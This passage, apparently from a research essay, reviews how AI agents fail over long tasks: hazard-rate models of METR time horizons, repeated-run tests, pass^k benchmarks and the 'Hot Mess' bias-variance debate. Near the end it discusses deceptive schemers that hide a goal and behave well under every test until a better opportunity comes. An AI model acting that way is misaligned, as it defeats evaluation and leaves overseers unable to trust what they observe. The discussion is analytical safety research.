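The scale s stretches the curve to fit longer or shorter horizons. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k − 1), so the shape k determines how the rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate falls, and if k is above 1, it rises. When k is 0.7, for example, the rate falls by about 19% each time t doubles.

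Hamilton got shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A shape in this range accounts for the gap between the horizons. Solving the formula for t at success rates of 80% and 50%, and dividing one by the other, gives

80% horizon / 50% horizon = 0.322^(1/k)

With k = 0.7, the ratio is 0.198, or about one fifth, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. This agreement isn't independent support for the Weibull curve, because Hamilton fitted the curve to METR's results.

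The shape has large effects on tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, as these success rates calculated from the formula show:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.37, as for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/70 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| 1/5 of the horizon | 87% | 80% | 68% |
| The horizon itself | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 32% | 41% |
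| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 16% | 31% |

Hamilton suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep a higher risk of random failure throughout. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but the way those rates changed over the course of a task was no closer to the human pattern.

This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to stop assuming a constant hazard rate. Ord was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 remained puzzling. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only ordinary, so Ord had expected its shape parameter to be more like a person's,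 but the estimate was close to those for other models.

The Weibull curve didn't clearly fit the data better than METR's curve, as each fitted better for seven models. Their predictions differ mainly for very short and very long tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve implies. Hamilton estimated that researchers would need more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart on easy tasks.

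### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard rate

These curves compare a model's success on one-hour tasks with its success on other tasks that take two or three hours, rather than tracking the model through a single task. This comparison can be misleading if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The model has a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing, and a constant 30% chance for each hour of a hard one.

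| | One-hour tasks | Two-hour tasks | Three-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Success on all tasks | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Apparent failure rate in the last hour | 40% | 25% | 16% |

The success rate drops from 60% at one hour to 45% at two, a loss of a quarter of the successes, so the apparent failure rate in the second hour is 25%. This rate falls from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third because the model has already failed most of the hard tasks. The pooled results alone would wrongly suggest that tasks become safer as they go on. Easy tasks make up three quarters of the successes at one hour and nine tenths at two hours, so the pooled failure rate approaches the 10% that applies to easy tasks.

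A Weibull curve through the success rates on one-hour and two-hour tasks has a shape parameter of 0.64. This is within Hamilton's range for leading models, although no task in the example has a falling hazard rate.

The pooled failure rate can fall even when the risk of failure rises on every task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model's risk of failure rises from 10% in the first hour to 20% in the second on easy tasks, and from 70% to 90% on hard ones. It completes 72% of the easy two-hour tasks and 3% of the hard ones, or 37.5% overall. The pooled failure rate is 40% in the first hour and 37.5% in the second, among attempts still running.

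Demographers have long known about this effect, which occurs in populations because the frailest members tend to die first. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, and that averaging them would make the hazard rate seem to decline. Hamilton also warned that human time and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

Tasks of similar length differ in difficulty for models. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and got mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in six out of six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

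Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, modelled tasks that differ in difficulty but share the same shape, and found that the shape of a pooled Weibull curve is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. A pooled shape of 0.7, for example, can come from tasks whose own shape is 0.7, 1, 2 or any higher number. β in METR's curve is also only a lower limit. When β is below 1, the hazard rates within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. The same holds when β is exactly 1, except that the Weibull form rules out falling rates. By METR's formula, β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is across the whole range that Kwa and colleagues reported.

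More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a perfectly measured curve of this sort would be compatible with hazard rates that rise within every task.

### What a second run adds

Zhao's solution is to have the model attempt each task twice. In the example with constant hazard rates, the model completes 60% of one-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, it would succeed on both attempts 36% of the time (0.6²). But it succeeds twice on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, which averages 45%. The extra 9 percentage points show that the tasks differ in difficulty.

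The 45% is also the model's success rate on two-hour tasks, because when the hazard rate is constant, the model is as likely to get through the first hour twice as to get through two hours once. This holds for both the easy tasks and the hard ones, so it also holds for any mixture of them.

This equality does not hold if the hazard rate rises during a task. In the example where the risk rises in the second hour, the model still succeeds twice on 45% of one-hour tasks, but it completes only 37.5% of two-hour tasks. Its single-run success rate must therefore fall to 45% at some length below two hours. If the hazard rate fell during each task, the second hour would be less risky than the first, and the single-run rate would fall to 45% at some length above two hours.

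To test whether the hazard rate within tasks is constant, researchers can measure how often a model succeeds in both of two attempts at tasks of a given length, then find the longer task length at which it succeeds equally often in a single attempt. The hazard rate is constant if the longer tasks take exactly twice as much human time. For a Weibull curve, they take 2^(1/k) times as much, which is about 2.7 times when k is 0.7 and 1.4 times when k is 2.

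The method works only if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and the runs are independent once task difficulty is accounted for. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, their agreement will look like a difference in difficulty and make the hazard rate seem to rise.

### Repeated runs in METR's data

Zhao applied the test to two sets of results that METR has published. The older release has 170 tasks and the newer one has 228, but 155 tasks are in both, so the two releases don't provide independent tests. METR (2026) reported in January that its estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher in the newer release, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower.

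Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks. No model's 95% interval was entirely on the side of a falling rate in any of the analyses. But many intervals were too wide to rule out a fall, so this doesn't show that the rates are constant or rising.

For the strongest models in the older release (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), the results suggested rising hazard rates. To reduce the effect of faults shared between runs, Zhao compared runs that METR had launched in different batches, at least an hour apart. Succeeding twice at a task was about as hard for these models as succeeding once at a task 1.2 to 1.35 times as long. The upper ends of the intervals ranged from about 1.4 to 1.7, all below the factor of 2 that a constant hazard rate requires.

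The results from the newer release are less consistent. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals that excluded a constant or falling rate. When Zhao used every pair of runs, nine of the ten did. But none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on, or only those with estimated times.

Smaller samples make intervals wider, which could explain part of this. But the typical estimates also moved closer to a constant rate, so combining the two kinds of task may have created some of the apparent rise. Cotra notes that METR had to estimate human times more often for long tasks than for short ones. The mix of timed and estimated tasks therefore changes with length, and Zhao shows that such a change can bias the test in either direction.

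METR's data can't confirm the calculation's other assumptions, which are that METR's type of curve is correct, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun was unrelated to their difficulty. Comparing runs from different batches also doesn't remove every correlation between them. Zhao calculated that a remaining correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8 could by itself make a constant hazard rate produce the results for the five older-release models. That correlation would be strong, but the check for correlation within batches was too imprecise to rule it out.

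Random errors in the human times threaten the finding less, because they would either make a rise look smaller than it is or leave the estimate unchanged, depending on the kind of error.

### Growing risk or growing difficulty

Even if the results for these five models are right, they don't show that a model becomes more likely to fail as it works. To conclude that, we would have to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task carries the same risk of failure as an entire one-hour task.

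METR's tasks don't fit that description well. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that can't easily be split, so it would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where every repair exposes new problems. The shortest tasks come from a different collection than the longer ones, and Kwa and colleagues found a jump in the success rate at a task length of about one minute, where the two collections meet.

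The alternative reading is that tasks get harder for a model faster than they get longer for a person. A task that takes a person twice as long may need an idea the model can't come up with, or more understanding than it has, rather than just twice as many ordinary steps. The model could then fail much more often on longer tasks without becoming less reliable as it works through them.

The size of Zhao's estimates gives some reason to take this reading seriously. Converted into Weibull shapes, they range from about 2.3 to 4.1. If these shapes described risk within a task, each doubling of the time worked would multiply the hazard rate by about two and a half at the lowest shape and by almost nine at the highest. Errors that lead to more errors could make risk rise, but this would be a very steep rise. If a model always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, two runs of the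 same task would always agree, and Zhao's calculation would give an infinitely high shape. We would therefore also see high shapes if most failures happened on tasks beyond the model's ability.

Other evidence shows that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore much harder than extending it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This supports the distinction between time and difficulty, but difficulty grew more slowly between 2 and 30 minutes than the alternative reading would predict.

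If Zhao's results reflect difficulty, they also weaken Ord's original explanation for the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons, which was that slips become more likely with every hour. The gap could instead exist because a model has mastered most half-hour tasks but only half of the two-hour ones. Its average success rate would then be a poor predictor of its chance on any particular task.

### An experiment that could decide

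Zhao proposes testing models on the same task at several lengths. Researchers could take an eight-hour project and add automatic tests at the points a person would reach after one, two and four hours. They could then run the model many times and measure how often it fails between one test and the next, counting only the runs that passed every earlier test. Because every run is on the same project, a mixture of easy and hard projects couldn't produce the pattern.

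A rise in failures between checkpoints could still mean that the later parts of the project are harder. To check, researchers could start some runs at the four-hour checkpoint with correct work already in place. If those runs failed as often as runs that had done the first four hours themselves, the difficulty of the later work would explain the rise. If they failed less often, something about the long run, such as its full context or errors the tests missed, would be making the model perform worse. Zhao also suggests planting errors to see whether the model recovers or makes more of them, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

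Nobody seems to have run this experiment on METR's tasks, and even a clear result might not apply to games. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A programmer can also run the code, read an error message and undo a change, while a chess player can't take back a move. Any explanation of chess blunders based on METR's results is therefore an extrapolation from a different kind of task.

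Chess would be convenient for Zhao's experiment because an engine can grade the first 10, 20 and 30 moves of a game separately, so each game provides tasks of several lengths. Researchers could have a model play many games from the same starting position, then compare its blunder rate on move 31 with that of a fresh copy given only the board at that point. Both would face the same position in each game, so any difference would have to come from what the model had carried over from the first 30 moves.

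## Whether the same model fails the same way twice

In the last game of the 2025 exhibition, o3 lost its queen by playing 12.Bg2, but the record doesn't show how often it would have chosen that move. The position was too hard for o3 if it would have played the move nine times out of ten, but the move was a slip if it would have played it only once in a hundred attempts. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to give a model the same task several times.

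### Two agents that average 80%

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass^k is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, whereas pass@k usually means the probability that at least one does.

Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 80%. One has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the other always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

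| Agent | One attempt succeeds | All four succeed | At least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Always solves the same tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a program can check the results, the agent that fails at random is more useful, because it solves nearly every task within four attempts. Without such a check, the agent that fails the same tasks each time is safer, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

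Real agents fall in between. As with Zhao's pairs of runs, the more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more pass^k exceeds the average success rate raised to the power k.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, as a striking example of unreliability. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but all eight of its attempts at a task succeeded only 25% of the time. That is still far more than the 2% or so (0.61⁸) expected if every task had been equally hard, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor at others.

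### Three attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs on current models. It gave 12 models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group, in workspaces full of messy and conflicting files. The models ran in up to five harnesses at three levels of reasoning and attempted each task three times in each setup, for 53,100 runs in total.

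| Result of three attempts | All models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All three passed | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| One or two passed | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| None passed | 38.8% | 24.9% |
| Average for a single attempt | 44.4% | 62.5% |

If every task had been equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, all three attempts would have passed on 24% of tasks and all three would have failed on 5%. The actual figures were both much higher, so most of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. But its results still depended on luck in about a quarter of cases.

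An average over many tasks can look steady even if individual runs differ as much as Sonnet's did in Vending-Bench. In ShellBench, a model's pass rate in a given harness typically varied by only about 2 percentage points between attempts, because good and bad luck on different tasks mostly canceled out. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, an agent's overall score varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while its score on a single task varied by an average of 6.9 to 13.2 points.

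Small improvements take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement in pass@1 takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

Some of the variation in ShellBench came from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions judged repeatedly, 6 received both a pass and a fail. The agents may therefore have been somewhat more consistent than the table suggests.

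The grading was also strict, because an agent had to meet every criterion to pass. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In another 331, they failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness but only one of nine in OpenClaw, so the harness may affect how often a model makes the same omission.

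### Why reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that repeated success is only one part of reliability. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide it into four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
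- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the request.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does.

They tested 15 models on 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each task. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score, which averages every dimension except safety, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

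The models tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall. But on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, so a user would get little warning of a particular failure.

The slow progress is partly due to how consistency is scored. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². With five attempts, this is 1 if all have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. An agent that always fails a task therefore scores 1, and its score falls if it starts to succeed occasionally. In the results published on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 17% of tasks and has an outcome consistency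 of 0.80. The agent ranked first for reliability solves 75% and scores 0.83.

*ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild circuits by experimenting on their pins, reports a similar effect. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored similarly in both of their trials only because all the scores were near zero. Most models in the Princeton study also handled tool failures and format changes almost perfectly, which left little room for their robustness scores to improve. A small rise in overall reliability can therefore accompany a large increase in the number of tasks an agent solves every time.

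The February version of the study also contained an error that gave every task with mixed results a consistency score of zero. The final version corrects this and removes several ways agents could find the answers to GAIA questions.

The tracker still lists only 15 agents, the newest of which include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so we can't assume that its findings hold for late-2026 models. GPT-5.5 was already fairly consistent on some tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.829. An agent with a 79.5% chance of success on every task would have an average outcome consistency of only about 0.48 over five runs, so GPT-5.5 was much closer to an agent that always solves the same tasks. Its broader consistency score, which also covers its steps and use of resources, was 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA,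 according to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*.

### Rankings on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested whether reliability falls as tasks get longer. They gave 10 open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to 5 minutes, and the longest at least 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

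The average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where some tasks that take a person an hour require just a few actions from an agent.

Some models' rankings changed as the tasks got longer. GLM-4.5 Air was first on the shortest tasks, with a success rate of 95%, but fourth on the longest, with 67%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks, at 76% and 75%, but on the longest Qwen fell to 34% and Llama to 55%. A test with only short tasks would not have shown this difference.

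Other changes in rank are less impressive. The top four models were within 2 points of one another on the shortest tasks, less than the margin of error, so GLM's first place means little. Llama rose only from seventh place to sixth on the longest tasks, according to Khanal and colleagues' own figures, although they say it rose to third or fourth. All these rankings use average success rates, so they show which models cope better with long tasks but not which ones succeed repeatedly at the same task.

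Khanal and colleagues conclude that for most models, success fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Their figures don't support this either. If long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones, as they assume in one calculation, eight of the ten models did better than a constant error rate would predict.

One of the two harnesses gave the models a memory, a set of notes that they could add to and that appeared in the prompt on every turn. The notes didn't improve any model's average score on the longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues say that they hurt six models and made no difference to four, but two of the six lost only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as one of the four. The other four of the six clearly did worse, with Kimi K2.5 losing the most at 0.14. Writing notes used up steps, and the growing notes took up space in the context. These results cover only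 one simple kind of memory.

The study also reports that strong models "melted down" most often, with DeepSeek V3 doing so in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. But it detects meltdowns automatically, by a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses. At the chosen threshold, four different tools in five actions can be enough, and an agent that is working well might use that many. An agent stuck repeating one action wouldn't trigger the test.

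### Splitting error into bias and variance

Pass^k shows how often an agent succeeds repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead asked how much of a model's error is consistent. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

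On a pass-or-fail task, we can score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target. If a model passes with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to its failure rate, 1 − p.

The two agents that average 80% have the same average error, 0.20, but differ in how much of it comes from variance. The random agent has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 on every task, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%. The consistent agent has no variance on any task, so its error-incoherence is zero.

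Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula based on answer probabilities. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

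### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the programming tasks, with the number of actions. Some safety questions had no single right answer, so Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and this variation also rose as the reasoning got longer. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

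Models write more when questions are hard, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of length and difficulty. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions.

Hägele and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same question. For each question, they split a model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result, but uncertainty might, since a model that starts down an unpromising path may write more and also be more likely to reach an unusual answer.

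Another experiment suggests that long reasoning doesn't itself make answers inconsistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is having trouble, even though more reasoning usually helps.

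As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Some of the rise may come from how error-incoherence is calculated. On a single pass/fail task, it is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which equals p, the success rate. A model that improves from never solving a hard problem to solving it half the time therefore goes from 0% to 50% error-incoherence.

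Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to that point, but bias shrank faster with size than variance did. The models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. Error-incoherence rose with each step, as expected if small errors accumulate without correction.

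Averaging o4-mini's attempts at the science questions divided the variance by the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. For example, if an answer has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 0.04 while the squared bias stays at 0.04, so the error-incoherence falls from 80% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical when an agent acts in the world, because it can't reset the situation and try again. The agent can still compare several proposed actions before choosing one, as MAKER did for each move in the Tower of Hanoi.

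### Whether variance says anything about goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from their results that AI failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents, caused by unpredictable behavior, than the steady, competent pursuit of an unintended goal, which is one worry about advanced AI. Their blog post goes further, describing failures as "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder.

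RobertM objects to this inference in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but we can't tell from this whether it would pursue a harmful goal. If the second number is the squared bias, the model passes a task 99.9% of the time, and its error-incoherence is 99.9% because it almost never fails. RobertM adds that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as extremely coherent.

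Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare the rock's results with the ideal ones. This reply answers the joke about the rock but not the main point, because the broken model has an objective and still scores as coherent without pursuing any goal.

They also disagreed about deceptive schemers, AI systems that hide a goal of their own. RobertM said the paper rules them out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. But that would happen only if the test gave the schemer a reason to act. A schemer that behaves well in every test while it waits for a better opportunity would make no errors to divide into bias and variance.

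The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Suppose a chess player has agreed to lose and makes a different blunder in each game. The results show pure bias, because the player always loses, but the moves look mostly like variance. A consistent goal can therefore lie behind inconsistent actions. Hundreds of attempts at ShellBench's restaurant task failed in the same way, by not naming their sources, but no hidden goal is needed to explain that consistency.

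Hägele and colleagues give a more theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Almost no possible systems that change over time behave like an optimizer, which steers towards a fixed goal, so they think building one takes considerable effort. In the same exchange, RobertM dismissed this as a vacuous attempt to define the danger away. Rarity alone is indeed weak evidence, since almost no possible computer programs play good chess either, but people built Stockfish because they were looking for one that did.

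A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* offered an analogy that supports part of the idea. An infant can do only a few things, most of them plainly to get food or sleep, while an adult has many interests that don't fit together. But adults affect the world far more than infants do, so becoming less coherent in this sense doesn't make a system harmless.

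*The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledges that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as the model's other errors disappear. The paper's conference abstract uses "incoherence", while the current version uses "error-incoherence", which makes it clearer that the measure describes a model's mistakes rather than its goals.

### Unanimous runs in METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either passed the task every time or failed it every time. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people. This result seems to contradict the idea that models fail inconsistently.

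The extra agreement could come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which the 60% estimate ignores, or from the shared technical faults that Zhao had to consider. It therefore doesn't show that one run influences the next.

The 83% also includes successes, while error-incoherence describes only errors. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks many times and gets mixed results on 17 of them, passing each of those half the time. Its error-incoherence then depends on how many of the other 83 it solves.

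| Always solved | Never solved | Solved half the time | Failure rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0 | 17 | 8.5% | 50% |
| 60 | 23 | 17 | 31.5% | 13% |
| 45 | 38 | 17 | 46.5% | 9% |

If the model in the top row passed the mixed tasks 90% of the time instead of 50%, its error-incoherence would be 90%. Unanimity of 83% is therefore compatible with almost any level of error-incoherence.

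ShellBench's figures allow a more direct estimate. The shares of tasks that GPT-6 Astra passed in a single attempt, in at least one of three attempts and in all three imply a variance of about 0.09 and a failure rate of 0.375, so its error-incoherence is about 23%. For all the models together, it is about 20%, and GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench imply 26%. Most of the error on these tasks therefore came from failures that would probably happen again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that incoherence dominates.

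These estimates count only passes and failures, so an agent that fails a task three times for three different reasons counts as perfectly consistent. Some of Hägele and colleagues' measures would register the differences between its wrong answers. The estimates also don't show what happens as tasks get longer, which is the subject of Hägele and colleagues' main claim. METR's published runs could help test that claim, because they include repeated attempts at tasks lasting from seconds to many hours. If error-incoherence fell as those tasks got longer, the two sets of results would conflict.
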